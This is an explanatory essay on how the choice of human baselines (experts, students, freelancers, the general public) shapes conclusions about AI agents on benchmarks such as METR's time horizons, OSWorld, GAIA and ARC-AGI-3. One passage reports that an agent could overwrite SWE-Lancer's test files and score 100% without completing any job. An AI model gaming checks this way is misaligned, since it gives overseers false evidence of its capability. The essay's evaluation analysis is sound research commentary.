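# Choosing human baselines for AI agent evaluations, and how the choice changes the conclusions

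## What a human baseline is and what it is used to show

An AI agent is an AI model that works on a task over many steps, using tools such as a command line or a web browser. An agent repairing a bug, for example, may read the program's files, change a line, run the tests and try again if they fail. Developers call the tools and the code that connects the model to them "scaffolding". Two international expert reports, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, also define an agent as working with little human oversight.

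Researchers measure agents with benchmarks, which are sets of tasks with a rule for scoring attempts at them. A score means little by itself, since 40% would be poor on tasks that any office worker can finish but remarkable on tasks that most professors fail. Researchers therefore compare the agent with a human baseline, which is the measured or estimated performance of people on the same tasks. Baseliners are the people who attempt the tasks so that researchers can compute a baseline. The reference population is the group that the baseline is supposed to represent, such as the general public, freelancers or senior specialists. Baseliners are usually a small sample, and scoring them carefully does not ensure that they resemble the reference population.

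### A score or a time

Baselines come in two main forms. In the first, people attempt the tasks under set conditions and researchers record their scores. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a framework from Google DeepMind, proposes a baseline of this kind. A large sample of people would do the same tasks as the AI system, with the same instructions, response format and tools. Researchers would then calculate the percentage of the sample that the system outperforms on each of ten mental faculties, such as memory and reasoning. A system above the median on all ten would match at least half of the sample on each faculty.

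In the second form, researchers record how long people need to finish a task. The best-known measure based on these times comes from METR, a research non-profit. Its paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), used both forms. Most of the longer tasks came from HCAST, a collection of software, machine-learning and cybersecurity problems. Baseliners worked towards a target score on these problems, and the time they took became the length of the task. On RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research problems, baseliners were told to score as high as they could in eight hours. The average score of those who spent between seven and nine hours became the pass mark for the agent.

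When several people finish a task, METR combines their times with the geometric mean, so that one very slow attempt doesn't dominate the result. If two people take one hour and four hours, the geometric mean is two hours (the square root of one times four), while the ordinary average is two and a half. When a task has no usable times, an expert's estimate replaces the measurement. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that this is the case for 29% of the 228 tasks it analysed.

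David Rein, a METR researcher, explained in episode 47 of the podcast AXRP why METR measures time, even though a score is simpler. Benchmark builders have usually looked for questions that fewer and fewer people can answer. Models now solve olympiad mathematics problems but have struggled with errands that require no special knowledge. By timing people who already have the relevant expertise, METR hopes to remove expertise from the measure and get closer to something like the number of actions a task requires.

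The host, Daniel Filan, objected that tasks that take the same time can differ in difficulty. Multiplying two two-digit numbers by hand takes a couple of minutes, and so does solving an easy differential equation for somebody who knows how, though the equation is plainly harder in some sense. Rein agreed that difficulty for people is also an important axis, and called his own answer speculative. A completion time exists only for people who can complete the task, so researchers using any time baseline have already chosen a population before they start timing.

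### The 50% time horizon

The 50% time horizon converts human times into a single number for each agent. It is the human completion time of tasks at which the agent is predicted to succeed half the time. Kwa and colleagues obtain it by fitting this curve to an agent's passes and failures:

p(success) = σ(β(log h − log t))

Here t is the time people take to finish the task, and h is the agent's 50% time horizon, in the same units. The slope β sets how quickly the agent's success rate falls as tasks get longer. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into a probability. When a task is as long as the agent's horizon, the two logarithms cancel, and the probability of success is σ(0) = 1/2. The agent's results determine h and β, while t comes from the human baseline.

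With natural logarithms the formula simplifies to p = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β), which is easier to work with. Take an invented agent with a horizon of 60 minutes and a slope of 1:

- On a task that takes people 15 minutes, t/h is 1/4, and the predicted success rate is 1/(1 + 1/4), or 80%.
- On a task that takes people four hours, t/h is 4, and the rate is 1/(1 + 4), or 20%.

A second invented agent with the same horizon but a slope of 0.5 would succeed on 67% of the short tasks and 33% of the long ones. Because agents with the same 50% horizon can differ this much in reliability, METR also reports an 80% horizon, calculated as h(1/4)^(1/β) (METR, 2026). This is 15 minutes for the first agent and under four minutes for the second. For the real models Kwa and colleagues tested, 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons.

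The simplified formula depends only on the ratio of t to h, so the fitted h scales with the baseline times. If a different group of people had taken six times as long on every task, h would also be six times as long, and a ten-minute horizon would become a one-hour horizon with no change in the agent's performance. Kwa and colleagues therefore caution that a time horizon is always relative to the tasks and to the baseliners' skill and context. Context here means knowledge of a particular project or workplace, which an insider has and a skilled outsider lacks. On its page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR advises readers to think of a two-hour task as one that a new hire or a freelancer could complete in two hours.

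A two-hour time horizon refers to how long the tasks take a human expert, not how long the agent works. According to METR, agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The 50% success rate that defines the horizon is an average across tasks, so an agent's chance of success on a particular two-hour task can be much higher or lower. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

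It is also unclear whether human time measures difficulty for an AI. Nguyen and Fithian tested this on METR's data from 26 models by letting difficulty follow a flexible curve in the logarithm of human time instead of a straight line. Human time predicted difficulty well overall, but the curve was nearly flat between about two and 30 minutes, so longer tasks in that range were only slightly harder for the models. Raising a model's time horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

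METR has since moved to longer tasks. Its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds more open-ended tasks and tasks estimated to take people far longer than those in the original suite, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Human baselines are harder to collect for such long tasks because someone has to pay skilled people to do them.

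### The argument behind "human-level"

People who call an agent "human-level" on the strength of a benchmark rarely spell out their argument. It goes like this:

Premise 1: The agent scored X.

Premise 2: These people scored Y, which is no higher than X, under conditions C.

Premise 3: These people, under conditions C, stand for the people we care about.

Conclusion: The agent matches the people we care about.

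An argument from a time baseline has the same structure, except that the second premise states how many hours people took instead of what they scored. The conclusion is that the agent can do tasks that take those people that long, at a stated success rate.

Any of the premises can be false. The first does not show ability if the answers were in the model's training data, which is why Burnell and colleagues want test questions kept private. The second may rest on very few people. METR (2026) estimates that 80% of individual baseliners' times fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length, so one person's time is a noisy estimate. These are ordinary measurement problems, and researchers can reduce them with private tasks and more baseliners.

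The dispute is about the third premise. Testing another hundred people of the same kind would make Y more precise, but it would not show whether they were the right people to test. Two readers can accept every figure in a results table and still disagree about whether the agent is human-level, because one is comparing it with the average adult and the other with a senior engineer.

A human baseline depends as much on the test conditions as on the people tested. *CogArena* (2026), a benchmark of interactive experiments from psychology, takes nearly all its human figures from published studies; no participants completed the benchmark's own versions of the tasks. Its developers acknowledge that a gap between agents and people could therefore come from how they implemented the tasks. For example, they removed deadlines for agents, so an agent could never run out of time on a trial. In the visual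 recognition task, their images are probably easier than the photographs in the original study. People would likely beat the published figure on the new images, so the comparison favors the agent.

A reader can check the third premise only if the evaluators describe their baseliners, which a bare claim of "expert-level performance" does not do. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological evaluations, says developers should state how many people took part, what qualifications they had and how the developers recruited them. If developers call the baseline "expert", they should name the field of expertise. They should also report important differences between the human test and the AI test.

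Using a human baseline to judge whether an agent can do a job also assumes that the benchmark tasks resemble the job. If they don't, choosing better baseliners won't help, because an agent may match exactly the right people on the benchmark and still fall short at work. Real jobs involve other people and goals that no program can score, and METR notes this limitation in its own suite.

### Which people, for which question

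Who "the people we care about" are depends on what somebody wants to know, and a baseline may serve several quite different questions.

- Can the agent replace a worker? The comparison is with the people who would otherwise do the job, whether they are experienced staff or hired freelancers, working with their usual tools.
- Can the agent help a novice do harm? The population is novices, and evaluators need to test them twice over: some with the agent and some as unaided humans, meaning people who work without AI tools. The difference between the groups is the agent's uplift. The agent's score when it works alone cannot supply that number.
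- Does the agent match the best people? This requires leading specialists. Burnell and colleagues concede that even a system in the 99th percentile of their sample would need further scrutiny, since no practical sample is likely to include the full range of human ability.
- Is the task solvable at all? One success by anybody is enough. Kwa and colleagues made sure that people had completed every task in their suite at least once, but left these check runs out of the baseline, because in-house staff had done many of them or the method had differed.

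METR and Google DeepMind choose different human baselines because they ask different questions. Rein, of METR, wants to know how an agent compares with the people who do technical work. He rejects the idea of timing a random person off the street, since such people do not do these tasks in the real world. Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind want to know whether a system has the general abilities of an ordinary adult, and where it falls within the range of human cognition. A sample of software engineers would not show this, so they want a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. Both choices are sensible, but results from one setting should not be carried over to the other, for instance by treating a win over typical adults as evidence about engineers. This mistake can have practical consequences, since company safety frameworks and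 some regulations tie safeguards to what an AI can do.

An example with invented numbers shows how far the answers can diverge. A benchmark has 100 maintenance tasks from one company's software. The agent completes 40% of them. Three groups of people attempt the same tasks with the same tools and the same amount of time:

| Group (invented) | Score | Agent's score | Result for the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
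| General public | 30% | 40% | Wins by 10 points |
| Contract programmers | 60% | 40% | Loses by 20 points |
| The company's own engineers | 95% | 40% | Loses by 55 points |

"AI outperforms humans" accurately describes the first row, and "AI completes less than half of what staff can do" accurately describes the last. The 95% baseline is the relevant one for a manager considering replacing an engineer, and the 60% baseline is relevant for one who would otherwise hire a contractor. The 30% baseline is of little use to either, because neither would have given the work to a random member of the public.

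The table is less helpful on the other questions than it looks. The engineers' 95% does not prove that all 100 tasks are solvable. If every engineer failed the same five tasks, those tasks may be faulty, and the highest possible score may be 95%. The agent's ten-point lead over the public also does not show how well a member of the public could score with the agent's help. That person might reach 70% by catching the agent's mistakes, or stay near 30% after trusting its wrong answers. No one in the example has tested this.

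## How agent benchmarks choose their humans

Benchmark developers can get a human baseline by recruiting people to attempt the tasks, or by building the tasks from work people have already done and looking up their results. Some do neither. The question a benchmark is meant to answer should determine who the humans are, but cost and convenience seem to matter at least as much. Students are cheap and easy to find, professionals are expensive, and competition leaderboards are free.

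### Hired professionals

METR's human baselines are among the more expensive. The baseliners for its time horizon paper were professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Kwa and colleagues report that they averaged about five years of relevant experience, with more among the software engineers, and that most had attended one of the world's top 100 universities. The HCAST and RE-Bench baseliners were contractors from outside METR. They worked in the same computing environment as the agents, and METR recorded their screens and audio to catch cheating.

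The totals count attempts, and one person could make many. Just over 800 attempts took 2,529 hours. Of these, 558 were on HCAST and RE-Bench, and 286 of them succeeded. The other 249, of which 236 succeeded, were on SWAA (Software Atomic Actions), a set of 66 one-step tasks that METR wrote to measure early models such as GPT-2. A SWAA attempt takes seconds, so practically all the hours went into the 558 HCAST and RE-Bench attempts, at about four and a half hours each. METR therefore paid for nearly nine hours of skilled work per success on those two benchmarks, including failed attempts. Even so, it had to use estimates for 21 HCAST tasks. The remaining HCAST tasks average about four successful attempts each.

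METR used its own staff as the human baseliners for SWAA. Its usual recording set-up adds seconds or tens of seconds to every attempt, which is too much for a task that takes two seconds, so staff answered the questions in a custom web app. In one task, they chose which of four files was most likely to contain a password. The clock started after they had read the general instructions and stopped when they chose an answer. Four people answered each multiple-choice question and three answered each fill-in-the-blank question. METR then dropped the tasks that more than one baseliner had failed, which reduced the set from 71 to 66.

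The suite thus has two groups of humans, and it switches from one to the other at a task length of about a minute. The timing method changes there too. METR staff watched recordings of 50 contractor attempts and found that on tasks of five to 15 minutes, between a quarter and three quarters of the time often went on reading instructions or working out how to submit, whereas SWAA times include almost none of this. Kwa and colleagues observe that models' success rates jump between the two sets of tasks. Because the people, the timing method and the kind of task all change at the same point, it is hard to tell how much of the jump comes from the tasks themselves. The switch also means that GPT-2's two-second horizon is in staff time, while the horizons of recent models are in contractor time.

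### Students on computer-use benchmarks

The best-known computer-use benchmarks relied on students for their human baselines, although tests of everyday computer use would seem to call for everyday computer users. A few developers do recruit from the general public. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) recruited 486 people this way.

OSWorld tests agents on ordinary desktop work, such as editing a document or changing a setting. Its human baseline came from computer science students who had basic software skills and had not seen the tasks before. They solved 72.36% of the tasks, taking a median of 111.94 seconds per task. WebArena tests agents on working copies of websites, including a shop and a forum. Five computer science graduate students attempted 170 of its tasks, one from each template, and solved 78%.

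*OS-Omni* (2026), which introduces a newer computer-use benchmark, gives a second figure for human accuracy on WebArena, 88%. This figure comes from OSWorld's developers, who gave their own students a sample of 100 WebArena tasks for comparison. The two results differ by ten points, even though both groups were computer science students working on the same benchmark. An agent that scored 83% would therefore exceed only one of the two human baselines.

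*OS-Omni* also shows how easily a paper can compare human times that were summarized differently. It reports that people took a mean of 200.97 seconds on its tasks and describes this as 1.80 times OSWorld's 111.94 seconds, but OSWorld's figure is a median. A few very slow tasks can raise a mean a lot while barely changing a median, so part of the difference may come from the choice of statistic. Counting steps instead of seconds wouldn't help much, because tasks with fewer steps can take longer. People needed the fewest steps on *OS-Omni*'s Android tasks, about 46, and took 207 seconds, while on its macOS tasks they needed about 89 steps and took only 165 seconds.

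*VisualWebArena* (2024), a follow-up in which agents also have to interpret images, describes the mistakes its human participants made. Seven college students attempted 230 tasks and solved 88.7%. Some had helped write the benchmark, but none attempted tasks they had written themselves. Most of the errors were minor. One student put an item in the shopping cart when the task said wishlist. Others searched for a post for five or ten minutes, decided the task was impossible and gave up. The developers note that a strong agent could do well on the tasks the students failed. Such an agent would have shown more patience than the students, which is useful in a product but is not what most readers take "above human level" to mean.

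Agents scored far below all these figures when the benchmarks came out in 2023 and 2024. By June 2026, according to *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 had reached 83.5% on OSWorld-Verified, a repaired version of the original benchmark. That is 11 points above the students, but they attempted the original 2024 tasks, some of which later broke. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) found that 13 of the 46 tasks in OSWorld's Chrome section no longer worked because the live websites they depended on had changed. Repairing such tasks raises the score an agent can get but leaves the students' 72% unchanged. The students were also new to some of the software. An office worker who uses a spreadsheet every day would presumably beat 72% on the spreadsheet tasks.

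*OSWorld 2.0* has 108 much longer workflows, such as filing an expense claim across several applications. Its human figure is completion time. The median task takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours, roughly 48 times as long as in the original OSWorld. Claude Opus 4.8 completed 20.6% of these tasks, although the same paper reports that it scores well above the human baseline on the original benchmark.

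About 90% of the new tasks came from annotators the developers had trained in-house. They learned each field by watching tutorials, reading documentation and trying out the software. Two other annotators then had to complete each task, and the developers removed any that remained infeasible or ambiguous. This is sensible quality control, but it also guarantees that people can do every remaining task.

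GAIA, a set of questions that require web searches and other tools, has a human score of 92%, achieved by the annotators who checked the questions. The developers kept questions on which independent annotators agreed and corrected or dropped the others. Removing questions that people get wrong raises the human score. The developers did not also remove questions that agents get wrong for reasons unrelated to ability, so some of the gap between people and agents comes from how the questions were selected.

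### First and second attempts

Developers must also decide how many tries the humans get. *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (Yin, Guan and colleagues, 2026) measures how much this matters. The paper's benchmark, BreakingWeb, runs each task once on a normal website and once on the same site with a fault added, such as a message that says "Saved" when nothing was saved. On 140 of the tasks, a person made one attempt with only the instructions, then immediately repeated the task after a reset, whether or not the first attempt succeeded.

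People passed 76.4% of tasks on the normal sites on their first attempt and 80.7% on their second. On the faulty sites, they passed 66.4% and 75.0%. Second attempts took about half as long. The strongest agent, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed 72.1% on normal sites and 44.5% on faulty ones.

When Yin and colleagues compare this agent with people, they use the second attempts, which puts it 8.6 points behind on normal sites. Against first attempts it is only 4.3 points behind. They also report that faults reduce agents' pass rates three to five times as much as people's, again using second attempts. With first attempts the ratio is roughly two to three. The agents began every run with no memory of earlier ones, so the first attempt looks like the fairer comparison. People still cope much better with the faults, but by less than the headline ratio suggests. (The agent's figures also cover all 519 tasks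 in the benchmark, not just the 140 that people attempted.)

*TIMEWARP* (Ishmam and Marino, 2026) tests agents on an encyclopedia, a news site and a shop, each rebuilt in six designs from different periods of the web. It used a more generous rule for people, who could retry a task they had failed but were not told the result of the first try. They reached 97.1%, while the agents' scores are averages over three runs.

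Success within two tries and average success per try are different quantities. Someone with an 80% chance of solving a task on each independent try will solve it within two tries 96% of the time (1 − 0.2² = 0.96), while an equally able agent scored by its average would get 80%. In TimeWarp, the retries can explain at most part of the gap between people and agents, because the best agent scored 37.7%. The comparison mainly shows that people find old-fashioned websites easy. It is weak evidence about the leading agents, because all the agents tested were built on small open models with 12 billion parameters or fewer.

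### Two people per task

*AppSci-Bench* (Srivastava, Kaur and colleagues, 2026) shows what a very small sample can and can't settle. It tests agents on work that applied scientists do for businesses. The agent interviews a simulated client, works out what the client needs, and then builds and tests an AI system to meet that need. The seven tasks include building systems that check invoices against contracts and turn recorded phone calls into structured records.

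Two people attempted each task, and neither had helped write it. They had a soft limit of four hours and could use Claude Code, a coding assistant, running Claude Opus 4.8. Srivastava and colleagues compared each attempt with the average of three successful builds by an agent running the same model.

On invoices, both people scored 0.99 and the agent 0.72. On slide decks, the people scored 0.43 and 0.64 and the agent 0.70. Averaged over the seven jobs, people narrowly beat the agent, by about 0.58 to 0.54, but the result depends heavily on which person represents the humans. The agent loses six of the seven jobs against the better human attempt on each, but against the worse attempt it wins four, ties one and loses two. On phone calls, one person scored 0.45 and the other 0.74, and two people are too few to show which score is typical. Srivastava and colleagues rightly treat each human attempt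 as only a point of comparison.

A newer model may already have passed these two-person averages. Claude Opus 5, running in Claude Code, leads the benchmark with 59.1%. That score uses the lowest result across three builds for each test case, so the model's average must be at least 59.1%, slightly above the human average of 58%. People still have a clear lead in drawing out requirements that the client had not volunteered. They drew out 83% of these, compared with 65% for Opus 5, the best of the models.

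### Leaderboards, first solves and finished work

Several benchmarks take their human figures from existing records of people trying to win a competition or earn a fee. These people had real incentives and, in most cases, far more time than any research group could pay for, but the drawback is that nobody selected them as a sample.

MLE-bench uses 75 past competitions from Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the most accurate machine-learning model for a given dataset. Evaluators look up where the agent's submission would have placed on each competition's leaderboard, and they usually report how often the agent would have won a medal. *BRIDGE* (Liu, Gala and colleagues, 2026) splits each competition into three tests: whether the agent makes a valid submission, beats the median entry, and wins any medal.

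The standard for a Kaggle medal depends on the size of the competition. With fewer than 250 teams, the top 40% get at least a bronze. With 1,000 teams or more, only the top 10% do. The median entry is just as hard to interpret. People who thought they had no chance mostly stayed away, which raises the median relative to data scientists in general, but other people submitted something quickly and never came back, which lowers it. Beating the median therefore shows only that an agent did better than half the entrants, and a company can't use a leaderboard to find out how the agent compares with its own data scientists.

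Cybench takes its tasks from four capture-the-flag contests, in which teams break into deliberately vulnerable systems to recover a hidden string. Its human baseline for each task is the first-solve time, which is how long the fastest team took. Slower teams and teams that gave up don't affect this number. First-solve times range from under five minutes to over 24 hours.

A first-solve time is the fastest of many times, so it gets shorter as more teams take part. If times follow a log-normal distribution and vary as much as those of METR's baseliners (80% within a factor of about three), the fastest of ten equally skilled teams would usually need about a quarter of the typical time, and the fastest of a hundred about an eighth. A Cybench task with a first-solve time of one hour might therefore take a typical successful team most of a working day. First-solve times can also overstate the work,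 because the contest clock keeps running while teams sleep or work on other problems. Either way, HCAST reports a geometric mean, so anyone who puts Cybench and HCAST times on one chart needs to convert between them.

SWE-Lancer uses the prices of about 1,400 software jobs from Upwork, a freelance marketplace, with real payouts totaling more than $1 million. An agent "earns" the price of each job it completes. This is easy to understand and gives big jobs more weight than small ones, but the prices don't measure human performance. Somebody finished every job, so the human total is the full $1 million by construction. Each price reflects what one client would pay and one freelancer would accept. The record leaves out freelancers who wanted more money or decided the job was too hard. Zhu and colleagues also found that an agent could overwrite the benchmark's test files and score 100% without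 completing a single job.

The Remote Labor Index, from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, compares agents' finished work with that of freelancers on complete freelance projects in fields such as design, animation and architecture. Each project includes the brief and files that the freelancer received. Evaluators compare the two versions and judge whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's as at least as good as the freelancer's. The main result is the share of projects on which the agent passes.

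GDPval, from OpenAI, does something similar for 44 occupations in nine sectors of the US economy. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the tasks from their own work and supplied their own finished version. Other experts in the occupation then compare that version with the agent's without knowing which is which. (Liu and colleagues replaced these experts with a language model, Gemini 3 Pro, which makes the test cheaper and removes people from the judging.)

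The usual GDPval figure is the share of comparisons that the agent wins or ties, so 50% means parity only if the judges never call a tie. Suppose an agent's work is exactly as good as the professionals', and the judges declare a tie 20% of the time. The agent wins 40% of the comparisons and ties 20%, so parity is a score of 60%, and an agent that scores 55% at the same tie rate is still behind the professionals.

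GDPval and the Remote Labor Index both compare the agent's work with one person's completed work. If two freelancers failed at a project and a third delivered it, the data would show only the success. The GDPval professional also wrote the task and so knew better than anyone what a good answer would look like, which makes the standard higher than what a client gets from an average hire. The students on OSWorld, by contrast, failed more than a quarter of their tasks, and every failure counted in the human score. A score of 75% is therefore above human level on OSWorld but would be 25 percentage points below the human standard on a benchmark built from completed jobs.

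The table sets these choices side by side.

| Benchmark | Who the humans were | How many | Time allowed or used | Tools | Human figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HCAST (METR's selection) | Outside contractors in software, machine learning and security | About 460 attempts | Up to 8 hours | Same environment as the agents; no AI tools | Geometric mean time of successful attempts |
| SWAA | METR staff | 249 attempts | Seconds | Custom web app | Geometric mean time of successful attempts |
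| OSWorld | Computer science students new to the tasks | All 369 tasks attempted | Median of 112 seconds | The desktop programs in the task | 72% of tasks solved |
| WebArena | Computer science graduate students | 5 people, 170 tasks | — | The test websites | 78% of tasks solved |
| *VisualWebArena* | College students, some of whom wrote tasks | 7 people, 230 tasks | Some gave up after 5 to 10 minutes | The test websites | 89% of tasks solved |
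| GAIA | Annotators checking the questions | At least 2 per question | — | Web and ordinary software | 92% of questions correct |
| BreakingWeb | Annotators | 140 tasks, 2 attempts per condition | Median of 76 seconds, then 32 (normal sites) | The test websites | Pass rate, separately for first and second attempts |
| AppSci-Bench | Applied scientists who had not written the task | 2 per task | Soft limit of 4 hours | Claude Code allowed | Same scoring as the agents |
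| MLE-bench | Kaggle entrants | Leaderboards of 75 competitions | Length of the competition | Whatever the rules allowed | Place needed for a medal |
| Cybench | Capture-the-flag teams | Fastest team on each task | Length of the contest | Their own | First-solve time |
| SWE-Lancer | Upwork freelancers | About 1,400 jobs | Until finished | Their own | Price paid |
| Remote Labor Index | Freelancers | 1 finished version per project | Until finished | Their own | Finished work, compared with the agent's |
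| GDPval | Professionals, 14 years' experience on average | 1 finished version per task | Until finished | Their own | Finished work, compared with the agent's |

### Benchmarks with no human baseline

Zhu and colleagues checked ten popular agent benchmarks against a long list of good practices, one of which was to report a non-AI result for comparison. Six reported one: BIRD (a database benchmark), Cybench, MLE-bench, WebArena, GAIA and OSWorld. SWE-Lancer, SWE-bench Verified, KernelBench and τ-bench did not. Srivastava and colleagues cite this study when they write that non-AI baselines are rare in agent benchmarks, but six out of ten doesn't really support the word "rare".

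Six out of ten may still overstate how well the field does. The ten came from a pool of benchmarks that major AI companies used between January 2024 and March 2025, and less prominent ones may well be worse. The check was also lenient, since a benchmark got the point for reporting any human result, whether it came from five graduate students or thousands of Kaggle entrants.

The missing four include some of the most cited benchmarks in the field. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real problems from open-source software projects, and companies routinely quote scores on it when they release a model. Each problem has a known fix, but there is no record of people attempting the 500 under test conditions. Annotators only estimated how long each problem would take an engineer who had spent a few hours getting to know the code, using four bands from under 15 minutes to over four hours. A score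 on SWE-bench Verified can therefore show that one model beats another, but not that a model beats engineers.

τ-bench, which tests agents on simulated customer service, had a serious fault that went unnoticed because there was no comparison. An agent based on GPT-4o had scored 35% on the airline tasks, an old result that seemed modest but respectable. Zhu and colleagues then tried an agent that only returned empty replies, and it scored 38%. Many of the tasks were deliberately impossible, such as changing a ticket that can't be changed, and the benchmark counted doing nothing as the right response. Human baseliners might not have exposed this flaw, since they would also have refused the impossible requests. The do-nothing agent did, and it cost almost nothing to run. Of the other benchmarks in the study, only GAIA reported a comparison of that kind.

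For benchmarks on which nobody has timed people, Liu and colleagues propose inferring human times from models' results. They estimate each task's difficulty from which models solve it and which fail, then convert difficulty into minutes using METR's tasks, for which human times exist. On METR's tasks, difficulty accounts for 81% of the variation in the logarithm of human time.

Liu and colleagues' method is cheap and seems reasonable as a rough guide to tasks that resemble METR's. It has two weaknesses as a replacement for baseliners. It estimates how long METR's staff and contractors would take, so METR's choice of people carries over to the new benchmark even if that benchmark covers law or nursing. The method also assumes that whatever is hard for models takes people a long time, but *OSWorld 2.0* reports that tasks people find easy often remain hard for agents. The method would assign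 such a task a long human time, and the comparison would then not show the agent's weakness.

Comparison with people is even less common outside research. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) surveyed teams that build and deploy agents. Only 39% compared their agent with a non-agentic alternative, a category that includes existing software as well as people. Another 26% said that no meaningful baseline existed. In the more detailed case studies, three quarters of the teams used no benchmark and relied on user feedback, monitoring, and A/B tests. Some teams had a good reason. For example, one team's agent replaced a personnel process in which staff and older software each did part of the work, so there was no separate human performance to measure.

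## Experts, novices and the general public

Researchers who want an expert baseline need a rule for deciding who is an expert. They might require credentials, such as a degree or professional certificate, or a minimum number of years in the job. They might give candidates a screening test and keep those who pass. Some count anyone who has studied and practiced the task as an expert, whatever their background.

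Credentials, years of work and screening tests select different people. The first two are easy to record, but two engineers with five years' experience can differ greatly in skill. A screening test measures skill more directly, but if it resembles the benchmark, it can inflate the human baseline by selecting people who would do well on the benchmark anyway.

A layperson has no training or work experience in the field. "Novice" is ambiguous, because papers use it both for people new to a field and for people new to a task. *GameWorld* (Ouyang, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of browser games, has a "novice" and an "expert" player, both computer science graduate students. Only the expert had studied the rules and practiced the controls beforehand. METR's contractors are experts in their field but new to the task, so even one with five years' experience would count as a novice by *GameWorld*'s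 definition.

It helps to ask about the field and the task separately:

| | New to the task | Has practiced the task |
|---|---|---|
| No training in the field | A member of the public trying an unfamiliar game | The same person after an afternoon of play |
| Trained in the field | A METR contractor | A maintainer repairing their own project |

Some studies define a human baseline without recruiting anyone from the population it describes. *WeirdML Time Horizons*, which estimates time horizons on a set of unusual machine-learning problems, uses "a median AI researcher" working without AI help. This description is more precise than "experienced professional", but a language model estimated how long such a researcher would take.

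### ARC-AGI-3 and the general public

The human study for ARC-AGI-3, a set of small turn-based video games, used laypeople as its baseline. Players see a grid of colored cells and can take a few actions, but nobody explains the rules or the goal. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols, so education should give a player little advantage.

The ARC Prize Foundation, which makes the benchmark, tested 486 members of the public, not selected for any training or skill, at a center in San Francisco. Each person tried about nine games in a 90-minute session, with one attempt per game. Staff prompted players to finish after 20 minutes on a game and stopped them after 30. Participants received $115 to $140 for attending, plus $5 for every game they solved. The foundation excluded sessions in which people rushed through the games with little effort, apparently having misunderstood the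 bonus.

Ten people tried each game without having seen it before, and the foundation considered the game for the benchmark only if at least two of them completed every level. Otherwise the game went back to its developer for changes. The foundation tested 414 candidates this way and published a benchmark of 135 games.

*ARC-AGI-3* reports that humans can solve 100% of the games, meaning that at least two of the ten people who tried each game solved it. This doesn't show that any one person could solve them all, which nobody tried to do, or that a typical person could solve most of them. Six or more people solved many of the games, but a game that only two people solved also counts. Even a game that just one person in ten can solve has about a one in four chance of passing the test, because its ten players will sometimes include two or more who can solve it.

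The failures also partly reflect a lack of patience. Half of the unsuccessful attempts lasted less than six minutes, long before anyone asked the player to stop. Players had another game waiting, with another $5 on offer, so it was reasonable to give up on a confusing one.

The agent's score depends on how many actions it uses. For each level, the foundation ranks the people who completed it by their number of actions and takes the middle one. If there are two in the middle, it takes the one who used more actions, hence the name "upper median". The agent's score for the level is then

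score = (h/a)²

where h is that person's number of actions and a is the agent's. If the person needed 10 actions and the agent needed 20, the agent scores 25%. If it needed 100, it scores 1%. A level is worth at most 115%, later levels count for more, and an agent can't reach 100% on a game without finishing it.

People who failed a level have no effect on the baseline, h. Suppose ten people attempt a hard level and only two complete it, in 40 and 60 actions. The baseline is 60. Under the same scoring rule, the faster player would get the maximum of 115%, the slower one 100%, and the other eight zero, for an average of about 22%. An agent that scores 100% on this level has matched the slower of the two successful players and done far better than the average person who tried.

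When the benchmark came out in March 2026, the best model scored 0.5%. By September, GPT-6 Astra had reached 62.7% with the foundation's own scaffolding, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, and 99.9% with OpenAI's, according to Constantin's *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (2026). In a post quoted in Marcus's *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the foundation added that the model surpasses human performance on 96% of levels. The 96% figure presumably comes from the run with OpenAI's scaffolding, since a model that beat humans on that many levels could hardly score as low as 62.7%. "Human performance" again means the median successful player, and the best players may well have been more efficient. In December, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100%, also with a special setup, according to Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026).

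### A novice and an expert at the same games

*VISTA* (Han, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compares one agent with several kinds of people. The agent uses scaffolding, also called VISTA, that saves every image it has seen so that the model can re-examine old ones. With this scaffolding, Claude Opus 5.0 completed all 25 of ARC-AGI-3's public games in 7,302 actions, 57.4% fewer than the human baseline of 17,135.

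The agent was plainly efficient, but several things complicate the comparison with "first-time human participants". The total of 17,135 sums the median successful player's action count on each level, so it isn't any one person's score. The agent was told to finish in as few actions as possible, while people earned their $5 however many actions they took. The agent may not have been a first-time player either. The models came out after the public games, and Han and colleagues acknowledge that the games could have been in the training data. The foundation made the public games easier than its private ones and refuses to list public-game scores on its official leaderboard.

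On *GameWorld*, the choice between a novice and an expert baseline reverses the result. Two graduate students, one a novice and the other an expert, each attempted all 170 tasks with the same limit of 100 actions per task as the agents. The novice completed 55.3% of the tasks and the expert 77.1%. VISTA with GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 63.3% over three runs. Han and colleagues use the novice as their human reference and report that the agent did better, but it scored about 14 percentage points below the expert.

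Each category had only one person, so the 22-point difference between them could come from practice, or the expert could already have been better at video games. Testing the same people before and after practice would have separated these explanations.

Han and colleagues also tried the agent on two further benchmarks, each with its own humans:

| Benchmark | Human reference | Human result | VISTA with GPT-5.6 Sol |
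|---|---|---|---|
| *GameWorld* | 1 graduate student new to the games | 55.3% | 63.3% |
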